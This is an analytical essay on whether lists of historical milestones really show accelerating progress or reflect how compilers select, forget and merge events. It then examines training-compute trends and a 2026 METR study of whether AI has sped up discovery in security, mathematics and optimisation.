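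The two compilers mostly chose different events, which Korotayev takes as evidence that they worked independently. But if history had moved forward in a few great jumps, two careful observers should have found mostly the same ones. The events they chose were different but similarly spaced. This could happen if both were sampling from a large number of events that really were coming faster over time, but it would also happen if both had spread their choices evenly over a logarithmic timeline.

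It is not very surprising that Korotayev got similar values of C, 1.89 for Panov's list of 20 events and 2.05 for Modis's list of 27. If 20 events are spread evenly over nine powers of ten, C is 1.5. With 30 events it is just under 2, and uneven spacing raises it slightly. An even spread also gives an exponent near 1, so the end date is the only parameter that could distinguish a real hyperbola from an artefact.

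Korotayev addresses the charge of bias in a later chapter, *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, which discusses whether the singularity could be a product of human perception. Harper (2020) concludes in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book, that the chapter clearly shows the hyperbolic pattern is real. That conclusion is fair for world population before 1970, because a population count doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a milestone. But it doesn't follow that the milestone lists are free of selection.

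### End dates that fall after the list

Under the simple 1/τ rule, the singularity should fall on the day the compiler finishes the list. Modis counted back from 2000, but Korotayev's best fit to Modis's list puts the singularity in 2029. This 29-year gap is the best evidence that the curve is not an artefact of how the lists are drawn up, though its strength depends on how precisely the data fix the end date.

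If C is exactly 2, each gap should be half the time left until T, so every gap implies an end date of its own. Modis's last six gaps give these:

| Milestone | Date | Gap to next (years) | Implied end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy, Buddha | about 440 BCE | 997 | 1557 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 2362 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | 2089 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2025 |
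| Modern physics | 1900 | 50 | 2000 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2040 |

The first three dates are spread over eight centuries, while the last three fall within 40 years. Adding one event can change even the last three. If we add the personal computer from Kurzweil's chart at 1976, the 45-year gap splits into gaps of 26 and 19 years, with implied end dates of 2002 and 2014.

Schmidhuber's end date of 2040 has the same weakness. He allowed an error of about 10 per cent on each date, which is 64 years for an event eight 80-year lifetimes before the end. If the end were moved to 2006, the year he published the list, that event and all the older ones would still be within the allowed error.

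The calculated date of the singularity also depends on the method. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) shows how Panov arrived at 2004. In his method, the time left until the singularity shrinks by a factor of 2.67 with each revolution. Panov first presented the list in 2003, so his result is almost exactly the date that the simple artefact predicts.

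A small change to the forgetting rule can also produce a delay. Since the probability of keeping an event can't exceed 1, the 1/τ rule has to level off for recent events. Suppose the probability is c/(c + τ), which is close to 1 for last year's events and close to c/τ for ancient ones. The density of kept events becomes k/(τ + c), and the fitted singularity falls c years after the compiler's date. A list compiled in 2000 therefore gives a singularity in 2029 if c is 29 years, about one generation. The underlying constant rate of events is then about one every twenty years, close to Lee's guess of one major invention every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution.

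This removes the contradiction but makes the explanation harder to test, since some value of c can fit any delay. The explanation that the curve is an artefact would be more convincing if lists from other periods had the same delay.

Other published dates differ much more. Leonid Grinin and colleagues chose their own set of transitions in technology and put the singularity in the early 22nd century. In an HSE interview, Korotayev said one singularity had occurred in 2018 and another would come in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. One chapter in the book that Harper reviewed uses a different model of hyperbolic growth and gives a date of 3930. Forgetting alone doesn't explain dates a century or more away, so the choice of events and models must matter too.

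### Redrawing the list for an earlier date

The two explanations imply different results for lists drawn up in the past. If the acceleration is real, lists from 1900, 1950 and 2000 should all give roughly the same end date, whereas if it comes from how people compile the lists, later lists should give later end dates.

A modern list cut off at an earlier date differs from the list someone would have drawn up at that date. Suppose the compiler in the earlier example worked in 2000. The chosen events fall in 400, 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975. If we delete everything after 1900, the remaining gaps are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. Continuing the series with gaps of 50, 25 and so on adds another 100 years and still ends in 2000, because the compiler of 2000 also chose the older events. Someone with the same habits in 1900 would have picked events from 300, 1100, 1500, 1700, 1800, 1850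 and 1875, and that series ends in 1900. Likewise, Kelly's claim about Franklin holds only if Franklin chooses the events himself, not if we give him Kurzweil's list with the last two centuries removed.

For economic growth, by contrast, Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* says that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with modern methods would have extended the trend to an end date in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. If so, the end date doesn't depend on when the observer lived. But nobody in Egypt or Rome recorded world output, so in practice the test means cutting off a modern reconstruction at an earlier date. It is still a better test than cutting off a list of milestones, because an estimate of output doesn't depend on which events seem memorable.

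A proper test would use chronologies and world histories published around 1900 and 1950, with fixed rules for turning their entries into milestones. It would have to cover only recorded history, since nobody in 1900 had reliable dates for the early Earth. It would also need many lists, preferably a century or more apart, because a single list gives the end date only to within decades. If the curve is an artefact with a delay of 29 years, the lists from 1900 should give end dates near 1929 and those from 1950 should give dates near 1979. If the hyperbola is real, both sets should give 2029. Dates in between would suggest a mixture.

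The known attempts to answer this question are informal. Schmidhuber imagines historians in 1525 who note the printing press in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540.

Lee imagines drawing up the list in 1906:

| Event | Years before 1906 | Gap to next (years) |
|---|---|---|
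| Printing press | 450 | 250 |
| Steam engine | 200 | 100 |
| Railway | 100 | 30 |
| Telegraph | 70 | 40 |
| Telephone | 30 | 18 |
| Radio | 12 | – |

Lee jokes that humans were due to transcend biology around 1945. That date is a rough guess, and five gaps are far too few to determine one. A plain hyperbola fitted to the logarithms of these gaps ends in about 1913. If the exponent can vary, as in Korotayev's method, end dates from the 1920s to the 2050s fit almost equally well, all with an R² of about 0.95.

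The number of recent events is more revealing. On a hyperbola that ends in 2029, about one milestone falls between 1806 and 1906. Modis's list has one, dated 1900, which combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. Lee's list has four in the same century, but Lee wrote it in 2006 to illustrate the argument, and Schmidhuber's historians are imaginary too. Real lists from 1906 that looked like Lee's would be strong evidence that later compilers had merged events that earlier ones kept separate. *The 21st Century Singularity*, a re-analysis that Korotayev republished in 2025, still starts from the list Modis compiled around 2000.

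## What biases have been found in lists of milestones?

Theodore Modis supplied most of the lists that Kurzweil overlaid, and later sharply criticized how Kurzweil used them. In his 2006 review of Kurzweil's book, Modis admitted that he had tried to find independent lists and had not succeeded very well. Paul Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis added them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. He had already seen the other twelve lists, and they heavily influenced both the dates and the guesses. Some of the source material was also weak, such as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online and that later disappeared.

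The guesses matter most for recent milestones. The last two come only from Modis's own list, and they strongly influence the date that a fitted curve gives for the singularity.

Modis (2012) granted in an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that people remember fewer events the further back they look, and that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. He still used milestones in later papers.

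Modis also objects to R² as a measure of fit, because an almost vertical line and an almost horizontal one are perfectly correlated even though neither describes the other well. That example is weaker than it looks, because a fitting procedure chooses the slope to suit the data and would never fit the flat line to steep data. A better objection is that R² is high for almost any curve that rises when the data rise, so a high R² doesn't show whether growth is steady or accelerating. For example, a straight line fitted to the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 has an R² of 0.95, although the steps between those squares grow from 3 to 19.

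Modis prefers chi-square, which adds up the squared differences between the data and the curve after scaling each difference by its expected error. Kurzweil had fitted US economic output with an exponential whose R² was close to 1. Modis got a chi-square of 3,250 for the exponential and 1,112 for a logistic curve, and a lower value means a better fit. But chi-square needs a realistic error for every point. For the milestones, Modis estimated the error from the spread of dates in each cluster, which is little help when only one list contains the event.

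### Counts that show a slowdown

In the year Kurzweil's book came out, the physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation had been declining since the nineteenth century. He started from 8,583 events in *The History of Science and Technology* by Bunch and Hellemans, kept the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, and divided the number of events per year by world population. The resulting rate was highest in the decade around 1845.

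Huebner fitted the yearly figures from 1453 to 2003 with a modified bell curve:

r = 15.11·P^0.3078 · exp(−0.00001732·[P^0.3078·(t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the calendar year. A larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, which moves the peak from 1832 to 1873. Multiplying r by P gives the total number of events per year:

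| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| 1800 | 0.9 | 14 | 13 |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16 | 23 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

Between 1873 and 2000, the yearly rate of innovations per person fell by almost two thirds, while the yearly total rose by more than half. By Huebner's formula, the total kept rising until about 1980. He acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but argued that each person had become less innovative.

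Huebner also estimated that by 2004 the world had reached 85 per cent of the technology that is economically feasible. That figure depends on the choice of a bell curve, which always implies a limit because the area under it is finite.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), an article in New Scientist, collected responses to Huebner. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary, but the same objection applies equally to his own milestones. John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation accepted the counts but thought that progress increasingly happens "under the hood", for example in the computation behind a car's design and supply chain. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice an innovation, it is probably minor. This defines innovation by what chroniclers notice, which leaves no way to find out whether their attention is biased. Eric Drexler, known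 for early work on nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He added that some of these had grown exponentially and others had not.

Huebner's second measure, US patents per US resident, does not depend on historians' judgement and also peaked early, in 1916. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that the rate fell to half its peak by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of it by 1999, and Smart pointed out that newer figures reached 95 per cent. A series starting in 1985 would therefore show patenting per person rising by half in fourteen years. Patent counts also depend on what inventors choose to patent and what the patent office chooses to grant, which can change without any change in how inventive people are.

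Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* (2003), which covers the arts and sciences from 800 BCE to 1950, took more precautions. According to nomagicpill's *Analysis and review of Murray's Human Accomplishment*, Murray built an inventory for each field from several reference works and counted people as significant if at least half of the qualified sources mentioned them. The inventories contain 4,002 significant people and 8,759 events, 1,560 of them significant.

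Murray stopped at 1950 to avoid the worst of what the psychologist Dean Simonton calls epochcentric bias, the tendency to give recent work too much recognition. Even so, ArtsJournal's *Measuring The Origins Of Ideas* reports that Europe's rate of achievement, adjusted for population, appeared to fall sharply from the mid-nineteenth century. This puzzled Murray because peace, prosperity and political freedom were increasing.

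The 50 per cent rule could have contributed to the decline. As nomagicpill notes, a source published in 1930 leaves out everything from 1930 to 1950. If many of a field's sources are old, its most recent figures are less likely to appear in half of them. The rule guards against overemphasis on the recent past, but it can also cause recent figures to be undercounted.

### How one history can speed up and slow down

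Between 1453 and 2003, Huebner counted 7,198 events and Modis counted five milestones. Modis's list is so short that adding or removing one milestone can reverse its trend, a problem that Huebner's list doesn't have.

They also measure different things. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* distinguishes progress per person from total progress. If the number of inventors doubles and each becomes a quarter less productive, total output rises by half. Someone studying how hard inventions are to make would call this a slowdown, while someone studying how fast technology changes would call it a speed-up. Huebner's decline would also have been 2.55 times as large if he had divided by world output per head instead of population, because output per head grew 9.62-fold in the twentieth century and population grew 3.77-fold.

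The limited length of a book can also make innovation appear to slow. If a historian gives every century the same number of entries, the yearly count stays flat and the count per person falls whenever population grows. Over the twentieth century it would fall by 73 per cent, even if people were as inventive at the end as at the beginning. Another compiler could cover the same events but give equal space to each tenfold step back in time, which would produce the apparent hyperbola derived earlier.

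### Forgetting

Attention to songs, films and scientific papers tends to fall quickly at first and then slowly. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020), which studies physicists and inventors, models this by dividing attention S into two parts. Communicative memory, u, is what people still talk about, and cultural memory, v, is what a community has taken into its lasting culture:

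S = u + v
u′ = −(p + r)u
v′ = ru − qv

Here p is the rate at which people forget what they were talking about, r is the rate at which they move it into cultural memory, and q is the rate at which they forget it from there. If attention starts at N, all of it communicative, the solution is

S(t) = N·[(p − q)·e^(−(p + r)t) + r·e^(−qt)] / (p + r − q)

For example, if p = 0.2, r = 0.1 and q = 0.01 per year, attention falls to 34 per cent of its starting value after 10 years, 13 per cent after 100 and about 0.002 per cent after 1,000.

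This kind of forgetting is too thorough to explain the milestone charts by itself. An apparent hyperbola requires a thousand-year-old event to be a tenth as likely to make the list as a hundred-year-old one, but in the example it gets about an eight-thousandth of the attention. A compiler who chose events only by how much attention they get would list almost nothing from before the Middle Ages, yet 20 of Modis's 28 milestones are more than 10,000 years old. Forgetting can still make lists overrepresent the last century or two, but the even spread over billions of years must come from history itself or from compilers who set out to cover every era.

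The way people keep records also affects what survives. Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2016), in *Human Collective Memory from Biographical Data*, counted the memorable people from each period who appear in present-day sources, relative to the population of the time. The number changed sharply with the introduction of printing, and again as newspapers, journals and pamphlets matured. Printing may have made people more likely to be remembered, or it may have helped more of them achieve something by spreading knowledge. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Huebner's series starts in 1453, just as printing began to spread in Europe, so either explanation could also apply to its early rise.

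### Uneven grain

Compilers also have to decide how much history fits into one event. Modis's 2012 table of milestones shows how much this can vary:

| Years before 2000 | Events combined in one milestone |
|---|---|
| 430 million | Cambrian explosion, first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles |
| 16.6 million | First orangutan, origin of the extinct ape *Proconsul* |
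| 19,200 | Invention of agriculture |
| 100 | Modern physics, radio, electricity, car, aeroplane |
| 5 | Internet, sequencing of the human genome |

The events in the first row took more than 200 million years. If the appearance of the orangutan counts as a milestone, then so should the first vertebrates, trees and reptiles, and adding them would make the pace of events in that era look several times faster. Agriculture is a single entry, though people in several parts of the world developed it separately over thousands of years.

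Merging recent events makes recent progress look slower, which reduces the apparent acceleration. Splitting the milestone dated 100 years ago, for example, would make the twentieth century look faster. The overall effect on the curve depends on how much a compiler merges in each era, and Modis did not merge evenly, because he used wider histogram bins for the more distant past.

Bunch and Hellemans's list has the same problem on a smaller scale. It includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, or about 4 per cent of all events in those years, based on Huebner's fitted curve. Huebner notes that deleting minor improvements like these would make the recent decline steeper.

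### The compiler's field and country

Eight consecutive milestones in Modis's list of 28 concern apes and early humans. Modis blames the specialists who drew up many of the lists he used, each of whom covered only a limited period and gave it extra weight. Without the first hominids, the first orangutan and the split between humans and chimpanzees, the gap between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the next milestone would double from 26 million to 52 million years.

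Geographic bias can distort the apparent pace in the same way. Modis's list has no milestone between 560 and 1461, a period in which Chinese inventors developed printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Adding one milestone at the year 1000 would split this 901-year gap, so the gaps from Greek democracy to the Renaissance would be 997, 440 and 461 years. The pace would then be roughly constant from 560 to 1461.

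In Murray's inventories, 72 per cent of the significant people from 1400 to 1950 came from Britain, France, Germany or Italy. Murray tried to prevent national favouritism by combining many sources and requiring each to cover its subject comprehensively, although many sources can still share a national preference. Huebner relied on a single book and had no such safeguard.

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) built a newer, much broader dataset for *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, using large language models to extract the date and place of technological innovations from Wikipedia articles. They found that one continent or a few countries accounted for more than half of the world's innovations through much of history. Innovation may really have been this concentrated, but Wikipedia's editors draw on many of the same histories that earlier compilers used, so agreement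 between this dataset and an older list is only partly independent evidence.

### Do innovations come in clusters?

A coincidental run of milestones can look like the start of an acceleration. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, because some theories of economic growth hold that major innovations arrive in clusters about fifty years apart. They often attribute this idea to Joseph Schumpeter, but Silverberg argues in *Long Waves* (2003) that Schumpeter expected one radical innovation to attract imitators and never claimed that unrelated innovations cluster.

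The natural comparison is a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at an average rate of λ per year. The probability of n events in a year is

P(n) = λⁿ·e^(−λ)/n!

If innovations occurred at random, at an average of one a year, 37 per cent of years would have none and 26 per cent would have two or more. Over two centuries, about four years would have at least four innovations each. A historian could easily find an explanation for each of these clusters, even though they arose by chance.

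In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) built a new series of basic innovations from earlier lists. They tested several precise definitions of clustering with a Poisson regression, which allows the expected number of innovations per year to change over time. The data supported only the weakest definition, overdispersion, in which yearly counts vary more than expected from a Poisson process.

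Overdispersion, where counts vary more than pure chance would predict, can come from how a list was compiled rather than from history. Compilers add variation when they split one invention into several entries or merge lists that cover different decades. Even if the overdispersion is historical, it is far from enough to show a fifty-year cycle. It also weakens any claim of acceleration based on a list, because a few unusually busy years are less surprising than a simple Poisson test suggests.

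*Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) also used a Poisson regression, on yearly counts from 1764 to 1976, and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The data cover only three and a half repetitions of the 61-year cycle, and each extra cycle adds a length, height and timing to fit, which gives the model a lot of freedom to fit random variation.

Silverberg's review describes a similar danger in economic data. Researchers usually remove the long-run trend before looking for cycles, and by choosing a flexible enough trend they can produce almost any long cycle they want. The same applies to acceleration, because a bend in the data that one analyst attributes to a speed-up can be part of the trend that another analyst fits.

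### A slowdown that may come from missing references

Selection can also make very large datasets appear to show a decline. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the Second World War. According to Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation*, the study covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that disruptiveness had fallen by at least 90 per cent.

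Their measure, the CD index, uses citations. When later authors cite a paper without citing the works it built on, the paper seems to have replaced its predecessors, which counts as disruption. When they cite the paper together with those works, it seems to have consolidated existing knowledge. In a simplified form,

CD = (D − C)/(D + C + B)

D is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, C is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and B is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1.

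If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so C and B are both zero. The paper then gets the maximum score of 1 if it has at least one later citation. That score is reasonable if the paper cites nothing, but wrong if the database failed to record its references.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that the reported decline was produced by papers with no recorded references, which score 1 and are more common in the data for earlier years. Suppose these make up half of the papers from an early year but only one in twenty from a recent year, and all the other papers average zero in both years. The overall average then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a drop of 90 per cent, without any change in science.

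Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline persists under other researchers' measures of disruptiveness and under the regression model their critics proposed. It also persists relative to randomly rewired citation networks, which show how the index would change if papers cited one another by chance. They add that the critics' dataset contains far too many works without references, as well as items that aren't research articles.

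These checks make it harder to attribute the whole decline to missing references, but they don't confirm the 90 per cent figure, because the real decline could still be much smaller. Checking a random sample of the papers themselves would give a more direct answer. If most of the early papers with no recorded references do have reference lists, their scores of 1 are mistakes, and correcting them would show how much of the decline remains.

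## Are AI's achievements coming faster when the list is fixed in advance?

Anyone who charts the progress of AI has to decide which systems to include, just as Modis had to decide which events to include in world history. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, is a good historical example. It has a natural unit and a true zero, although it measures what developers put into a model rather than what the model can do. Even so, charts of training compute have shown a very fast trend, a moderate trend and a near standstill, mostly because they plotted different models over different years.

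### Training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. The trend line was based on 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind published in late 2017. OpenAI chose results that were well known, gave enough detail to estimate their compute, and "used a lot of compute for their time".

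That last condition selects systems by how much compute they used, which is also what the chart plots. This can distort the slope because the condition wasn't equally strict in every year. The early entries include DQN, an Atari-playing program that used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute, while the latest entries were among the most compute-intensive projects of their time. OpenAI also listed some noteworthy recent results that needed little compute, but left them out of the trend.

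Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found a doubling time of just under six months for the years since 2010. The larger sample looks like the obvious reason for the difference, but it isn't. Over OpenAI's own period, their larger sample gives almost the same answer as OpenAI's:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | Trend line runs from | To |
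|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 10¹⁶ | 10²¹ |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10²³ |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²² |

The trend over the whole period is slower than the trend in either part because the second trend line starts at about a twentieth of the level where the first one ends. From late 2015, a few companies spent far more than anyone else on flagship systems such as AlphaGo. Seven of these systems fall in the last 27 months of the first period, so they raise the end of that period's trend line. In the second period, the flagships are spread throughout. Without the seven, the doubling time for the first period is 4.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the flagships as a separate trend, though they admit that they first picked out these systems by eye and set the numerical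 threshold afterwards.

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that compute for the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, when OpenAI's chart ended, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A single unusually large system can cause both results, because it makes the trend leading up to it look steep and the trend after it look flat.

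Estimates of training compute have also changed. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* put AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ operations, which fits OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase. A newer Epoch AI table gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. With that figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, rather than every 3.3 months. But if the endpoint is Google's 2016 translation system instead, the same table implies a doubling every 3.5 months, close to the original rate.

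Estimates from larger lists are closer to each other. Epoch AI finds that training compute for 428 notable models since 2010 grew 4.7-fold a year, doubling every 5.4 months. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020. Before 2010, the doubling time was about 21 months according to Sevilla and colleagues, and about two years according to OpenAI's later addendum. The speed-up around 2010 therefore appears whichever list one uses, although the earlier trend is based on only 19 systems.

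Even the large lists depend on a rule for what counts as notable. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion* criteria, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1 per cent of the costliest model's if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance
- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

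According to Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,128 of the 3,731 models in the database qualify. Recent models can meet the cost condition because they used a lot of compute, but few early models could have met it. Cheap recent models have also had little time to collect 5,000 citations. Both effects would make the trend look somewhat steeper than it is.

### Achievements that stop counting

The recency bias of historical lists has a counterpart in AI, where people often stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. For example, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many commentators attributed the result to brute-force calculation.

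This shifting standard usually hides progress. If people judge each achievement by the standard of its day, the standard rises as machines improve, and a real acceleration can look like a steady pace. But the shift can also create a false appearance of acceleration. Someone who lists past achievements by today's standard will leave out chess and reading handwriting, so most of the remaining entries will be recent.

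A list written in advance avoids both errors, because nobody can add or remove an entry after seeing the results. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but had not, as far as he knew, made any new discoveries. Sixteen months later, AI had contributed to enough discoveries for two researchers to ask whether discovery as a whole had sped up.

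### METR's search for a change of slope

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* on 14 August 2026. They gathered every public series of discoveries they could find, whether or not AI was involved, and looked for a change of slope. They chose this over counting announcements of AI discoveries because the importance of an announcement is hard to judge. They named January 2026 as roughly when an effect of AI might start to show. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the work but expect that some mistakes remain.

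**Software vulnerabilities.** The clearest change was in the number of known security flaws. The last column compares the yearly rate in 2026 with the total for 2025:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Counted up to | Rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl (data transfer) | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times |
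| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times |

The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all kinds of software, had already matched its 2025 total by early August.

AI is credited in public records with finding 15 of the 36 curl flaws and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, but only 11 per cent of those in Firefox and 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's. Most of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft therefore has no recorded link to AI. The people who found the flaws may have used AI without saying so, or people may have searched harder by other means because they feared what attackers could do with AI.

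The security firm VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more new flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Many of the new flaws may be unimportant, and METR found slower growth among the more severe ones. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the 2026 count of exploited flaws is still incomplete.

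The study concludes that mathematical discovery has probably sped up, but that the increase is hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. Paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, though, because AI also makes papers easier to write. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no rise in the number of theorems per paper. Brand also had a language model check 4,800 proofs, and it found slightly more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones. The sample ends before the surge in combinatorics papers, so it can't show whether the 2026 papers are better or worse.

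Paul Erdős's hundreds of problems give a larger sample. The rate of solutions appears to rise in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI produced many of them. But METR had to guess when each problem was solved from the papers cited on a website whose owner, Thomas Bloom, warns against using it to judge how quickly people solve problems. METR can't explain the rise in 2024.

Five shorter lists have better records:

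| List | Entries | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting sub-questions | 12, the last in 1998 | None |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | None |
| The Open Problems Project, in computational geometry | 78 | 17, of which 13 by 2010 | None |
| Ben Green's open problems (since 2018) | 101 | 16 | 2 |

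Neither list is strictly fixed. Green has revised his over the years, and the geometers' list does not show when some of its problems were added. The total for Green's list includes three solutions from 2026 that he had not yet marked, one of which settles only half of a problem.

The AI solution on Smale's list is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. METR calls the evidence from these lists weak, and a quick calculation supports this. Green's list had 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. At that rate, three or more solutions in seven and a half months would happen by chance about one time in nine.

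**Algorithms and optimisation.** None of the seven series in this group showed a clear change of slope:

| Series | What improves | Record up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | About 700-fold since 2019; five AI contributions, with a small share of the gain |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by 23 per cent, not unusual for this series |
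| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | Yearly gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of optimisation problems | Busiest in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
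| Matrix multiplication | Theoretical limit on the number of steps | Exponent fell from 2.3737 to 2.3713 in six improvements after 2010 |

Some of the seven series could reveal a break in January 2026 better than others. Gurobi's could not, because its last release came out in 2025. The Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent change too rarely to reveal a break within a few months. Stockfish is the best evidence of no change, because testers play 20,000 games with every new version against the same frozen opponent. The nanoGPT record is ambiguous because it stalled from January to August 2025 and has improved regularly since, perhaps with the help of AI that contributors didn't mention. A breakthrough on any other algorithm would leave all seven series unchanged.

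### Why would some fields speed up and others not?

METR was puzzled by the lack of change in optimisation. In January 2026 another team had used a simple model and very little computing power to improve the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. METR would have expected that technique to speed up the whole field.

The study offers several possible explanations. People may have spent more on looking for security flaws. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Language models may be better suited to some kinds of problem, or have had more training on them. Poor records could also make a real acceleration harder to detect, since uncertain discovery dates obscure changes in the slope.

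Secrecy could matter most for algorithms, because AI companies have good reason to keep efficiency gains secret. Google DeepMind did say in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a key step in training its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. An improvement like that would not appear in any of the public series. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders may see less acceleration than the companies do.

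Part of the difference may come from what each series counts. Every new security flaw adds one to the total, so ten times as much searching could produce nearly ten times as many flaws, at least until the easy ones run out. An optimisation series changes only when someone beats the record. Suppose people have made 1,000 attempts over ten years, and AI makes another 1,000 in one year. If the attempts are independent and each is equally likely to be the best, there is a 50 per cent chance that AI doesn't beat the record. Real attempts build on earlier ones, which makes new records more likely than this, but a large rise in effort can still be hard to see in a list of records.

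### Two Millennium problems in three months

The Millennium list is the most famous of the five. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. By August 2026, one had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also produced with AI. Three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems have now been solved.

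Both problems are also on Smale's list, where the number solved rises from five to seven. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's list as well, and is the first problem solved there since 1998. The two discoveries therefore count as five solutions across the three lists.

If solutions arrive at random, at a rate of one in 26 years, the expected number in three months is

λ = 0.25/26 ≈ 0.0096

and the chance of two or more is

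P = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ λ²/2 ≈ 0.000046

or roughly 1 in 20,000. This overstates the surprise, because nobody chose those three months in advance. There were about 104 such windows in 26 years, and the chance of a pair in at least one of them is about half a per cent. If the three months can start on any date, and not just at the start of a quarter, the chance doubles to about 1 per cent.

The rate of one in 26 years is also very uncertain, because it comes from a single event. Another calculation avoids assuming a rate. If three solutions are scattered at random over the life of the list, two of them will fall within three months of each other 5.6 per cent of the time, so by this measure the timing alone is only moderately good evidence of a speed-up.

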